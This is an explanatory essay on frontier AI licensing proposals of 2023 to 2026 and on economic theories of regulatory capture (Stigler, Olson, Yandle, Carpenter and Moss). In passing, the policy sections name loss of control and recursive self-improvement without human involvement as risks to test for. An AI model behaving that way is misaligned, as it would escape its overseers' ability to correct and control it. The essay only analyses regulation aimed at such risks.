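# Would licensing frontier AI models favour the leading developers? Economic theories of regulatory capture applied

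## What frontier AI licensing would require

In May 2023 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, told a US Senate subcommittee that Congress should create an agency to license the most powerful AI models. Developers would need a licence to build models above a certain level of capability, and the agency could revoke it if they broke its safety standards. Altman also asked for independent audits. Senator Dick Durbin said he could not recall large companies pleading with the Senate to regulate them before.

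A licensing rule forbids an activity until a public authority, or a body it empowers, has given permission. Doctors and nuclear plants operate under such rules, and a drug company needs permission for each new medicine. Since 2023, several of the leading AI developers (the few companies that train the most capable models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI) have asked governments to test, license or block such models. Their proposals vary widely, and much of what they ask for is not licensing. Critics say the rules would shield these companies from competitors, a form of what economists call regulatory capture. How far the critics are right depends first on what the rules would require.

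Two months after the hearing, Markus Anderljung and colleagues, several of whom worked at OpenAI or Google DeepMind, examined the idea in detail in *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023). They proposed safety standards for frontier models, registration and reporting so that regulators could see what companies were building, and some way of making companies comply, with licensing as one option they considered. In September 2023 Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, the Democrat and the Republican who led the subcommittee that had heard Altman, published a one-page framework for a law. Companies developing general-purpose models as sophisticated as GPT-4, OpenAI's best model that year, would have to register with an independent oversight body. To hold a licence, they would have to maintain programmes for risk management, testing before release and incident reporting.

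S. 5616, a bill in the U.S. Congress that ended in January 2025, would have created an AI Safety Review Office to oversee frontier models and the chips and rented computing power behind them, but it was never enacted. Later in 2025, Hawley and Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. According to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, the act would require every developer whose systems cross a compute threshold to submit them to a Department of Energy testing programme before putting them on the market. This makes testing a condition of release, which is close to a licence, though a licence would also require the systems to pass.

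### Frontier models and compute thresholds

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. The same model can write software, answer medical questions and draft a contract. Because the most capable models change every few months, a statute needs a fixed test for which models it covers, usually the amount of computation used to train them.

Training a model means repeatedly adjusting its billions of numerical parameters until its output improves, and every adjustment takes arithmetic. Lawmakers measure this arithmetic in floating-point operations (FLOP), such as a single multiplication of two decimal numbers. The two thresholds in use are 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP, a 1 followed by 25 or 26 zeros. A chip that does 10^15 operations a second, about the rated peak of a leading AI chip of 2023, would need some 3,200 years to reach 10^26. Ten thousand such chips would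 need about 116 days, and in practice longer, since chips rarely run near their peak.

A computation threshold is attractive because a developer knows roughly how much computation a training run will take before starting it, but learns what the model can do only afterwards. A rule that has to apply before training can hardly use anything else. More computation has also been associated with greater capability so far. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, points out that the scaling laws describing this relationship have over a decade of evidence behind them (Amodei (2026), in *Policy on the AI Exponential*). Training runs of this size cost so much that the threshold leaves out universities and nearly all companies.

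A computation threshold is only a proxy for capability. Developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computation, so increasingly capable models can fall below a fixed threshold. Anthropic (2026) concedes this in its Advanced AI Framework, published in June, and suggests that a threshold based on capabilities may eventually make more sense. The main bill before Congress, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), partly addresses the problem by counting the computation used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original training run.

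Under the bill, a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would review the thresholds at least every two years, taking into account advances in algorithmic and hardware efficiency. Those advances are a reason to lower the compute threshold, but the bill lets the Under Secretary only raise it. If a dangerous model takes 10^25 operations to train in 2028, Congress would have to change the law to cover it.

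### Which rules count as licensing

The weakest rule is disclosure. A developer must publish how it tests its models and what it found, and the authority can fine it for lying or keeping silent but has no say over the model. Registration goes slightly further, since the developer must also tell the authority that it exists and that it trains models of the relevant size. Registration in this sense isn't a licence, because the authority must accept every complete filing.

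An outside auditor may examine the models themselves or only check whether the developer follows its own safety policy, which is a much easier test. An audit becomes licensing only if the developer must pass it before releasing a model.

Licensing in the full sense can mean approving each model, as drug regulators approve each drug, or licensing the developer, as Altman described in 2023. A developer that loses its licence may no longer build frontier models at all. A regulator can combine the two, as aviation regulators do when they certify both the aircraft and the airline.

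Most of the 2026 proposals fall between audit and approval. They give an authority the power to block a model without requiring the developer to obtain permission first. This differs from licensing in practice when the authority does nothing, because it is short of staff or undecided. A licence requirement then keeps the model unreleased and the developer loses money, whereas under a power to block, the model is released and the public goes unprotected.

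### The proposals of 2026

At the start of June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order setting up voluntary federal reviews of new frontier models. On June 4, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a 269-page discussion draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Roll Call, 2026). OpenAI had published its own blueprint for a federal framework on June 2, and Anthropic published its framework eight days later. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026), a commentary for the Institute for Security and Technology, critiques OpenAI's blueprint provision by provision. In July, Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act, which is explained in the *Section-by-Section Summary* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026). On November 30, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) set out five principles for legislation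 that go well beyond what Amodei's company, Anthropic, had proposed in June.

| Proposal | Whom it covers | What must happen before training or release | Who tests | Who can refuse | State law |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's blueprint (June 2) | The most capable models; no number | Federal evaluation before public release, once the evaluating office has the capacity; if it misses its deadline, release goes ahead | The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department; certified private assessors for periodic reviews | Nobody | Federal law overrides state laws on the same frontier risks |
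| Anthropic's framework (June) | Developers of models above 10^25 FLOP that also earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development | The developer tests for four catastrophic risks and publishes a summary when it releases a materially more capable model | The developer, and at least one independent evaluator at regular intervals | A government agency or a court, under options that Anthropic leaves open | Override only if the federal law is at least as strong as the framework, and only on the same functions |
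| FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925 (July) | Developers of models above 10^26 operations, with extra duties for large and very large ones | A public transparency report before or at release | The developer; an annual outside auditor for large developers; a licensed evaluator for very large ones | The Secretary of Commerce, by temporary emergency order | As introduced, states could add no new duties in three areas; Trahan's November revision would let stricter state laws stand |
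| Amodei's five principles (November 30) | Companies at or near the frontier; no number | Risk assessment at the start of training, at first internal use and at release; a wait of 60 to 90 days before a much more capable model helps to build its successor | A government body or third parties that it authorises | The responsible authority, for training and internal use as well as release | Federal law sets a minimum; states may go further in most areas |

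None of the four would create a licence for developers, and none clearly requires approval of each model. OpenAI's blueprint is the furthest from licensing, despite containing the word "mandatory". CAISI would evaluate a model and recommend changes, and the developer would publish the findings and its response, then decide whether to release. If CAISI ran out of time, staff or hardware, the developer could go ahead without penalty. Khan judges that this is closer to advice than to a condition of release, and that the requirement is weakest when the evaluator is most overloaded, which seems right. The developer would still face embarrassment if it released a model against published federal advice, and liability if something went badly wrong.

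The FRONTIER Act does have a gate, though it stands open by default. Its duties rise in three steps:

- Anyone who has trained a model above 10^26 operations, or has started to, must publish a transparency report with each new model and report critical safety incidents, such as theft of the model's parameters or loss of control.
- A large developer, with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over the past 36 months, must also register, publish a safety framework that meets federal minimum requirements, and pay for an annual audit of whether it follows that framework.
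- A very large developer, with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over the same period, must in addition retain a licensed evaluator for continuing assessment.

These figures are lower than they look beside Anthropic's because they cover three years and include affiliated companies. A billion dollars over 36 months is about $333 million a year, a third of Anthropic's spending test, although the bill's compute threshold is ten times higher. The House bill also requires both the revenue and the spending, whereas either would suffice under Anthropic's rule. A well-funded laboratory with nothing yet on sale would therefore escape the upper tiers of the FRONTIER Act but fall under Anthropic's rule. In both schemes the money tests are partly meant to spare small firms.

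The FRONTIER Act would block models through emergency orders. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict a model's development, release or internal use on finding an "imminent catastrophic risk". The bill defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that the model contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident of certain kinds, such as one involving help with a biological weapon. A provisional order would last at most 45 days. A final order would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it only by making a new finding. The developer could demand a quick hearing, at which the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to court. An order would also cover models that someone later trains in substantial part on the blocked model's outputs. The penalty for ignoring an order would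 be up to $10 million per violation per day.

The only true licence in the bill is for evaluators, and anyone may build a frontier model. An applicant has to show that it is independent of the AI industry and submit a plan setting out its benchmarks and methods, which the Under Secretary must find adequate. An evaluator can lose its licence if models it verified fail the standard, unless it had identified the problem and the developer ignored its advice. In return, it gets immunity from lawsuits over catastrophic harm from the models it assessed, except in cases of wilful misconduct. If it concludes that a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the matter to the Secretary within 72 hours.

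Anthropic's June framework is harder to classify because it offers several options on the central question. Its firm proposals are about information. A developer would test for biological weapons, offensive cyber operations, loss of control and automated AI research, publish a risk report at least every six months, and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. Within six months of the law's enactment, it would also have to engage an independent evaluator, who would have access to its most capable models and the unredacted risk report. The evaluator would publish its own review and state whether it disagrees with the developer. To stop companies from choosing a lenient evaluator, Anthropic suggests that agencies rate evaluators and assign highly rated ones at random in high-stakes cases.

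Anthropic suggests that an agency could act if a developer's reports were missing, if the evaluator was unqualified, conflicted or given too little time or access, or if an assessment found a significant risk of catastrophic harm despite the safeguards. The remedies range from fines, through a ban on releasing further models until the developer fixes the problem, to restrictions on models already in use. But Anthropic also lists ways to limit the agency, such as making it sue in court for any remedy or forbidding it to act on its own assessment of risk, so its power would depend on which options policymakers chose. Khan describes the scheme as one in the style of the Federal Aviation Administration, in which the government can block or reverse a release. That comparison overstates the agency's control, because an airliner can't carry passengers until the regulator has certified it, whereas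 Anthropic's text lets developers release a model without waiting for the evaluator.

By the end of November Amodei was asking for more. The fullest account of his terms is in the Japanese outlet Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). Tests and audits would be compulsory, and the authority could halt a model's release, internal use or training if it posed an unacceptable risk to society. Independent evaluators would get nearly the same access as employees. When a model marked a large jump in capability, its developer would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to improve the next generation, and the authority could extend the wait. Amodei intends the wait to slow full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors without human involvement. The authority could also block a model that reached a given level of capability without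 meeting the safety and security standards for that level.

The waiting period is the nearest thing to a licence in any of the four proposals. A particular activity is forbidden for those weeks, and the authority can keep it forbidden, but the ban expires if the authority does nothing. Whether a future statute amounted to licensing would depend on whether it let a developer start training, or release a model, before the tests were complete. The five principles leave this open, so a bill based on them could create either a power to block or a requirement for approval of each model.

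Any such power also needs a standard to apply, and the proposals give little detail on one. The FRONTIER Act comes closest, requiring a developer to reduce the risk until a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking the probability and size of each into account. This test is coherent in principle, but there is no agreed way to estimate either the benefits or the risk. Khan notes that OpenAI's blueprint relies on the term "severe risk" without defining it. There are also no accepted measures of loss of control or recursive self-improvement. The blogger thezvi, who supports compulsory testing, raises a similar worry about Amodei's principles in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. He points out that the major developers already test their models before release, and that a duty to test does not constrain them by itself.

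Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have a bill that would permanently outlaw "superintelligent" AI. The bill falls outside the range of licensing proposals because no developer could get permission to build such a system.

### Existing law, and Congress in December 2026

The United States has no general licence for frontier models. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations to publish information about them and report critical safety incidents. The largest developers must also publish a safety framework. New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties from January 2027. Trahan's office counts Illinois's SB 315 as a third such law, and the FRONTIER Act's original clause on state law was aimed at all three. The European Union's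 AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk once its training passes 10^25 FLOP. The developer must then notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, reduce its risks and report serious incidents. It doesn't need the Commission's permission to release the model, though the Commission can later require it to restrict or withdraw the model.

There is no comparable federal law. The FRONTIER Act was referred to two House committees on July 23, the day it was introduced, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026), and the House has not passed it. Its most contested clause, Section 9, concerns pre-emption, the overriding of state laws by federal law. As introduced, it would stop states from adding "new substantive obligations" for AI developers on risk disclosure, outside audits or verification, and incident reporting. On November 19 Trahan released an outline of a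 version that would let states keep laws more protective than the federal one, as Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) explains, but she had not released the full text by the end of the month. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that the new version would also add disclosure and audit duties for recursive self-improvement, and that Trahan may go ahead without Obernolte.

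Congress has considered overriding state AI laws before. A 2025 budget bill contained a ten-year moratorium on them, but the Senate removed it that July by 99 votes to 1. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) lists the main attempts of the past year as an executive order of December 2025, a White House framework and a proposed statement by the Federal Trade Commission. None of these is a statute. States have meanwhile continued to legislate. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that the Utah legislator Doug Fiefia said at a panel on December 1 that he would bring back his bill on safety protocols and incident reports.

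The November 3 midterm elections gave Democrats control of both chambers of Congress from January, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. Bills that have not passed lapse when a Congress ends, so the FRONTIER Act will have to be reintroduced. The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), expects members of both parties to back compulsory rules for frontier developers, but considers the scope and timing of any law uncertain with a Republican president still in office.

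## What counts as regulatory capture

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on September 12, 2026, Amodei urged the leading developers to slow down together, and Sam Altman agreed. The next day David Sacks, a technology investor and former White House AI adviser, told them on X to go ahead and slow down. He wrote that Anthropic and OpenAI already had a duopoly at the frontier, so they needed nobody's permission (post reproduced in Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff*, 2026). Sacks told them to stop pretending that they needed a suspension of antitrust law, an approval process that would supersede product liability, or evaluators to police competitors "who aren't even at the frontier". If they made slowing down conditional on their preferred rules, he would regard it as "just another bid for regulatory capture".

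In October 2025 Sacks accused Anthropic of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", according to Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026). In August 2026 he called a proposed body for testing models before release a "DMV for AI", referring to the US offices that issue driving licences.

Others made the charge before Sacks did. In June 2023, a month after Altman asked the Senate for a licensing agency, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen argued in *Why AI Will Save the World* that some chief executives wanted a government-protected cartel. That October Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind of attempting regulatory capture. Critics on the left share the suspicion. In *There’s a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, Noah (2026) calls Trump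 a fool for saying that AI needs no regulation, but doesn't want Anthropic and OpenAI to design the rules.

These accusations combine three claims, that the leading developers would gain from licensing, that they can shape the rules, and that the resulting rules would differ from what the public interest requires. Any of these can be true without the others. Suppose an AI-assisted attack shuts down a power grid and Congress imposes strict licensing over the companies' objections. The leading developers might still gain, because smaller rivals would find the licence harder to afford. Or suppose Congress copied the reporting rules from *Frontier AI Regulation*, which employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind helped to write. The companies would have shaped the law, but it might cost them money and make the public safer. And if the FRONTIER Act's one-way compute threshold is a drafting mistake,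 it is poor policy but not capture.

### Defining capture

Daniel Carpenter and David Moss's *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014) defines capture as an industry deliberately directing regulation, consistently or repeatedly, away from the public interest and toward its own. Ernesto Dal Bó's *Regulatory Capture: A Review* (2006) gives a broad definition, any process through which special interests affect what the state does, and a narrow one, the process by which regulated monopolies come to manipulate the agencies that are supposed to control them.

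Neither of Dal Bó's meanings suits frontier AI very well. Under the broad one, almost all successful lobbying is capture, including lobbying for good rules. The narrow one assumes an existing agency, whereas the AI debate is mostly about what Congress should write into law before any agency can license models. Carpenter and Moss's definition covers the writing of laws as well as their application, and it requires harm to the public interest. In *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues draw on both lines of work for a test with two requirements, that the policy goes against the public interest and that industry influence produced it.

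This test separates capture from several things that resemble it:

- Lobbying is an activity, and it often fails.
- Influence means that the industry changed a decision, possibly for the better. As Wei and colleagues point out, regulators need the industry's technical knowledge, particularly in AI.
- Corruption means that an official takes a private benefit in return for a decision. It is one way to capture a regulator, but a captured official may take nothing and sincerely believe what the industry told them.
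- A coincidence of interests means that the policy helps the industry but would have been the same without it. Amodei wants tighter controls on chip exports to China, which would hurt Anthropic's Chinese competitors. If Congress would pass them anyway for military reasons, Anthropic gains and nobody has captured anything.

Carpenter's chapter on detecting capture, in the same 2014 volume, sets a demanding standard of proof. An accuser must state what the public interest requires, in a form others can dispute. They must then show that policy moved away from it and toward what the industry wanted, and that the industry intended this and acted effectively enough to have plausibly caused much of the change. Most accusations about AI don't state what the public interest requires. They can also only concern attempted capture, since no federal licensing law exists, and Wei and colleagues warn that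 such accusations can be premature while the debate continues.

### The public interest as a benchmark

The rival to capture theory is the public interest theory of regulation, which holds that governments regulate to correct market failures, such as a factory's pollution harming people who never bought its products. Richard Posner used that label in a 1974 survey, but the idea is much older. The market for frontier AI plausibly fails in this way. If a model helped someone cause a pandemic, the developer could pay for only a small part of the damage before going bankrupt, so it has too little reason to spend money on preventing one. Competition makes this worse because careful testing delays a release.

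The public interest theory has a poor record of predicting what governments do, and economists developed capture theory largely in response. But critics of licensing still need the public interest theory as a benchmark, because capture means that regulation departs from the public interest.

The benchmark is hard to apply because it depends on how likely a catastrophe is. Suppose, for illustration, that a licensing law costs the public $5 billion a year in compliance, delays and higher prices. If it lowers the yearly chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points, its expected benefit is $1 billion a year and the public loses. If it lowers the chance by a full percentage point, the expected benefit is $10 billion a year and the public gains, although the leading developers earn the same extra profit in both cases. Someone who thinks the risks are negligible will therefore see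 capture in almost any licence, and much of the dispute about capture is a dispute about risk.

It helps to look for capture in each feature of a rule as well as in the rule as a whole. Carpenter and Moss distinguish strong capture, where the public would be better off with no regulation or a completely different system, from weak capture, where the regulation still does some good despite the industry's distortions. A licence could be worth having overall and still include a requirement that raises rivals' costs without reducing any risk. The sensible response would be to remove that requirement.

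### Capture that bars entry and capture that weakens rules

Most people who use the phrase "regulatory capture" about AI mean that the rules would be too strict for rivals. This is entry-barring capture, and it goes back to George Stigler's 1971 model, in which an industry seeks regulation for its own benefit. Incumbents accept a rule that costs them something because it costs potential competitors more.

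Corrosive capture works in the opposite direction: the industry gets rules that are weaker than the public interest requires, or weak enforcement of rules that look strong. Carpenter introduced the term partly because the older theory barely addressed this. It's a serious possibility in AI, and most of the experts Wei and colleagues interviewed worried more about it than about excessive rules. AI safety specialists quoted by Common Dreams object that Amodei's November principles wouldn't stop the most dangerous advances, which is close to the reverse of Sacks's complaint.

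A further version of the charge is that the incumbents are colluding. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* argues that the leading developers lose money because each must keep spending on training to stay level with the others. If they all slowed down, they could all cut this spending without fear of a competitor overtaking them. They would gain from this even without a barrier against small companies, but the collusion would break down if an outsider could catch up while they waited. So an incumbent that wanted a cartel would want the slowdown to bind everyone capable of reaching the frontier, as would someone worried about safety.

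### Bootleggers and Baptists

The economist Bruce Yandle named this overlap in *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983). His example was bans on Sunday alcohol sales. Baptists supported them because they thought drinking was wrong, and bootleggers profited because they had no legal competition for one day a week. The Baptists gave politicians a respectable reason to vote for the law, and the two groups never had to meet.

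In Reason's *AI's Cozy Crony Capitalism*, Yandle applies the theory to Altman's 2023 testimony. He allows that Altman's moral appeal may be altruistic, but says OpenAI would get a first-mover advantage by helping to set the standards for everyone else. He also worries about regulatory sandboxes, in which companies try out new products alongside regulators, because competitors could use them to learn what others are developing.

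The theory is more useful for predicting which version of a rule will pass than for dismissing the Baptists, who may be right. Bruce Ackerman and William Hassler's *Clean Coal/Dirty Air* (1981) describes a well-known case. Amendments to the US Clean Air Act in 1977 led to a rule that pushed new coal power stations to install scrubbers, which remove sulphur from smoke, even if they burned low-sulphur coal from the western states. Environmentalists wanted cleaner air, while eastern mining interests wanted to remove the advantage of the cleaner western coal. Sulphur pollution was a real problem, but the coalition chose an unnecessarily expensive way of reducing it.

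In AI, unlike in Yandle's example, the same person can be both Baptist and bootlegger. Amodei has warned about the risks for years and runs a company that the rules would govern. Critics add that even Baptists outside the companies have ties to them. The evaluator METR, which Amodei named as a candidate for placing staff inside AI companies, says it takes no money from them. According to The American Conservative, however, part of its funding comes from Open Philanthropy, whose co-founder Holden Karnofsky now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei, Dario's sister. These ties are a good reason to ask who should choose the evaluators, but they don't show that Anthropic directs METR or that METR's findings are wrong.

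### What a company's support for licensing proves

The step from "they asked for it" to "it must be capture" goes roughly like this:

1. The leading developers ask for licensing.
2. A company asks for a rule only if it expects the rule to raise its profits.
3. Licensing would raise the leading developers' profits mainly by keeping rivals out.
4. A rule that keeps rivals out in this way is against the public interest.
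5. So the request is an attempt at capture.

The claim that leading developers ask for licensing was more accurate in 2023 than it is now, because none of the main 2026 proposals would require developers to hold a licence.

The claim about motive is the weakest. A chief executive who believes that frontier models could kill large numbers of people would also ask for compulsory tests. Self-interest can produce the same request without any wish to exclude competitors. Sacks himself says that the companies face "massive product-liability exposure" if their models enable a damaging cyberattack, and that customers already punish unpredictable models. A developer might also fear that an accident at a careless rival would lead Congress to ban everyone's models. Every licence keeps somebody out, and this one is meant to exclude reckless developers. The objection that it keeps rivals out has force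 only if it would exclude careful developers as well.

A company's request for licensing is weak evidence of its motive whenever both fear and profit would make the request likely. Suppose an observer thinks a company is equally likely to be acting mainly from fear or mainly for profit, and that a fearful company would ask for licensing 80% of the time and a profit-seeking one 60% of the time. After the request, the probability of the profit motive falls from 50% to 43% (0.6 divided by 1.4). If the 80% and 60% figures are swapped, it rises to 57%. These numbers are invented, and real executives can have both motives at once.

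The Straits Times' *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* reports that President Trump asked on social media when the leaders of any industry had ever called for regulation that would bankrupt them if strongly implemented, and that he called the warnings a hoax. Sacks thinks the rules would enrich the leading developers, while Trump thinks they would bankrupt them. If Trump is right, the profit motive can't explain why the companies ask for the rules, and sincere fear becomes a much better explanation. The warnings could still be a hoax if the companies are asking for strong rules because they expect weak ones. That would be corrosive capture, and the evidence for it would have to come from the details of what they ask for. Vice President JD Vance said the requests feel like a "Trojan horse", according to CBS News' *Trump dismisses push for AI regulation despite warnings from tech leaders*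 (2026), but his remark doesn't make clear which kind of trick he suspects.

The accusers have interests as well. Wei and colleagues question the sincerity of some corporate accusations, citing among others Andreessen, whose firm invests in AI start-ups, LeCun, whose employer published open-weight models, and Clément Delangue, whose company Hugging Face hosts such models. Jensen Huang, who has dismissed the risks as overblown, runs Nvidia, which would sell fewer chips in a slowdown. These interests do not refute the charge of capture, just as a developer's interest does not prove it.

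Amodei's September essay acknowledges that Anthropic's support for regulation has brought accusations of hype and regulatory capture. He partly accepts the demand that companies slow down by themselves, and committed Anthropic alone to giving outside evaluators access like that of employees. Beyond that, he wants regulation because it would also bind companies that refuse to cooperate, and he says that some kinds of coordination between competitors are legally difficult without government support. Sacks told the two companies that the easiest way to avoid superintelligence was to "agree not to build it". He is right that any one company can slow down without permission, but an agreement between competitors not to build a product could get them into trouble under antitrust law.

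### Four signs of motive in the proposals

The licensing terms a company asks for are better evidence of its motives than the fact that it asks for licensing. Four of these terms might distinguish between a company that wants protection from competitors and one that fears what it is building.

**Does the rule bind its sponsor first?** Anthropic's June framework and OpenAI's blueprint would each cover the company that wrote it, as any rule about frontier models would, so the test is whether the rule burdens its sponsor more than its rivals. OpenAI's blueprint does badly on this test because nobody could refuse a release under it, which leaves OpenAI with little burden. For Amodei's 60-to-90-day wait after a large jump in capability, the result depends on which earlier model is used to measure the jump. If a law compared each model with the best one anywhere, the leader would wait while the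 followers caught up. If it compared each model with the same company's previous one, every company would wait in turn and the leader would keep its lead.

Anthropic has also taken steps that no law requires. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reports that the company moved the start of training for its next model from November to January and assigned dozens of technical staff to alignment, security and monitoring, with more than 100 to follow. Anthropic also plans to try a 14-day waiting period, at most a quarter as long as the one Amodei wants the law to impose. The shorter period fits his argument that a company slowing down alone loses ground, but it would also fit a company that wants credit for restraint while giving up little. The training delay is more persuasive evidence of restraint because it puts off a product that Anthropic could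 have sold sooner.

**Does it exempt small firms?** Altman told the Senate in 2023 that he didn't want to slow down start-ups or open-source projects, and Lawfare notes that Amodei has repeatedly asked lawmakers to spare smaller companies away from the frontier. Anthropic's framework exempts them through revenue and spending tests. However, the leading developers give up very little by exempting these companies, because most of them build products on top of frontier models and are the developers' customers. The American Conservative compares the exemption to a Great Depression plan by Gerard Swope, the president of General Electric, for government-backed cartels that would cover only firms with at least 50 employees.

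An incumbent would most want to burden a well-funded laboratory about to reach the frontier. Anthropic's rule would cover such a laboratory before it had any revenue, but the FRONTIER Act's upper tiers would not, so the House bill would burden that rival less. However, a laboratory with no revenue can still train a dangerous model, so a safety advocate would also want to cover it. Covering it therefore doesn't show whether the motive is to burden a rival or to improve safety.

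**Does it leave liability intact?** An approval that shielded developers from lawsuits would greatly benefit the companies able to get it. Erick Erickson published a column on Townhall that raises this concern, and he says Anthropic's Claude wrote most of it. The column contrasts audits, which a large company absorbs easily, with liability, which grows with the harm a product does. It also points out that Amodei's September essay didn't mention product liability. His November principles do, and InfoCom reports that their safety rules would supplement existing tort law, leaving a company liable even if it had complied with them. Broadband Breakfast reports that the FRONTIER Act has clauses preserving generally applicable law. These should preserve ordinary negligence claims against developers, though not most suits against licensed evaluators. On this sign, the proposals look better than Sacks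 suggests.

OpenAI's blueprint does worst on letting states pass stricter laws, because it lacks the conditions that Anthropic's framework attaches to overriding state laws. Amodei's November principles and Trahan's revision of the FRONTIER Act both leave room for such laws.

This sign detects corrosive capture well but entry-barring capture poorly. An incumbent that wanted to exclude rivals might welcome fifty different sets of state rules, since it could afford the lawyers and a newcomer couldn't. Broadband Breakfast reports that the tech industry's trade group, the Computer & Communications Industry Association, counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025, of which 131 became law, and wants a single federal standard instead. OpenAI's combination of a federal test that nobody can fail and an override of state law is hard to explain as an attempt to keep competitors out, and looks more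 like an attempt to keep the rules weak.

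## Stigler's theory: industries acquire regulation for their own benefit

George Stigler, an economist at the University of Chicago, studied the regulation of electricity companies with his colleague Claire Friedland and found no evidence that it lowered prices for consumers. To explain why governments keep rules that fail at their stated purpose, he argued in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) that industries, "as a rule", acquire regulation and have it designed and run mainly for their benefit. He allowed for exceptions, such as heavy taxes on whiskey and playing cards, and thought the same theory could explain them. Writers on capture routinely trace the idea to Stigler, although he never used the phrase "regulatory capture" in the article, as Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”*.

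### What an industry can want from the state

Stigler began by asking why the US oil industry relied on government limits on oil imports instead of asking for a cash subsidy. By his figures, the limits cost consumers at least $5 billion a year in higher prices, while a subsidy of $2.5 billion would have pleased the industry just as much. Stigler's explanation was that the existing refiners would have had to share a subsidy with every new firm that entered the business to collect it.

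The state can tax, forbid and compel, which no private company can do. An industry can use these powers in four ways:

- It can get money. Airlines received $1.5 billion in air mail subsidies up to 1968, sometimes without carrying any mail. Cash attracts newcomers, so an industry that can't limit the list of recipients will usually want something else.
- It can keep new rivals out. Interstate trucking companies needed a federal licence, and the number of licensed carriers fell from about 21,000 in 1944 to under 16,000 in 1959, although the freight they hauled grew immensely.
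- It can get the state to act against substitutes, which customers could buy instead of its product, and in favour of complements, which they use along with it. Butter producers want the government to suppress margarine and encourage bread.
- It can get the state to fix prices. A licensed trucking company could add as many trucks as it liked, so the licensed companies would still have competed their profits away unless the state also controlled their rates.

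Control of entry matters most in the theory. Stigler's general hypothesis was that every industry with enough political power will seek it.

He also named three things that stop an industry from getting exactly what it wants. First, small firms have more influence in politics than in the market. For example, when the government first allocated oil import quotas, the smallest refineries got quotas equal to 11.4% of their daily oil use and the largest only 3.8%. Second, official procedure is slow and expensive. One study he cited found that federal reviews added 5 to 6% to the price of natural gas sold across state lines. Third, powerful outsiders can influence decisions, which is why railways had trouble closing unprofitable lines. Some industries have little use for state regulation in the first place, because nobody could enforce a limit on the number of domestic servants or fix the price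 of used cars, which all differ.

### Why a few companies can outbid millions of consumers

The public loses more from such rules than the industry gains, and Stigler thought voters would have rejected the oil quotas in a direct and informed vote. But people vote rarely, and on many issues at once. A party therefore can't win office by opposing the rules that benefit each industry, because the voters hurt by each rule barely notice it, while the industry will work to elect someone more helpful. An industry can supply the votes and resources that parties need through donations, campaign staff and efforts to persuade voters or keep them uninterested.

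Stigler's account of which groups obtain favourable regulation draws on Mancur Olson's *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). When a group wins a favourable law, every member benefits, including those who did nothing to help, so each is tempted to leave the work to others. Olson argued that a small group can overcome this problem because one member's share of the benefit may be large enough to justify paying for the campaign alone.

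Suppose, with invented numbers, that a licensing rule lets four AI developers charge 100 million users $20 a year more. The users lose $2 billion, of which the developers spend $800 million on compliance and keep $300 million each. One developer could sensibly pay for an entire $50 million campaign for the rule if this raised the chance of success by more than about 17 percentage points. The users could match that sum by giving 50 cents each, but no single contribution would change the outcome, and users who gave nothing would benefit equally if the rule were defeated. Most users would never learn that the rule existed. If the same gain were split among 4,000 developers, each would get $300,000, and none of them would pay for the campaign either.

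Sam Peltzman, a Chicago economist who extended Stigler's theory, saw this happen in 1971, when he worked on a White House plan to deregulate trucking and railways. He describes it in *George Stigler 50 Years Later* (2021), a collection of essays by Lancieri, Zingales and colleagues. Gerald Ford, then the Republican leader in the House, told the planners that most of the 435 districts contained some truckers and a branch of the Teamsters union, and that their lobbying had frightened members of Congress. The companies that shipped goods would have saved money, but they hardly lobbied, and the plan failed. A few years later, as president, Ford made deregulation a priority, and Congress soon enacted everything on the 1971 list. Olson's logic explains the defeat but not the reversal, which Peltzman attributes to inflation and the rising cost of rescuing bankrupt railways.

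### Stigler's two tests

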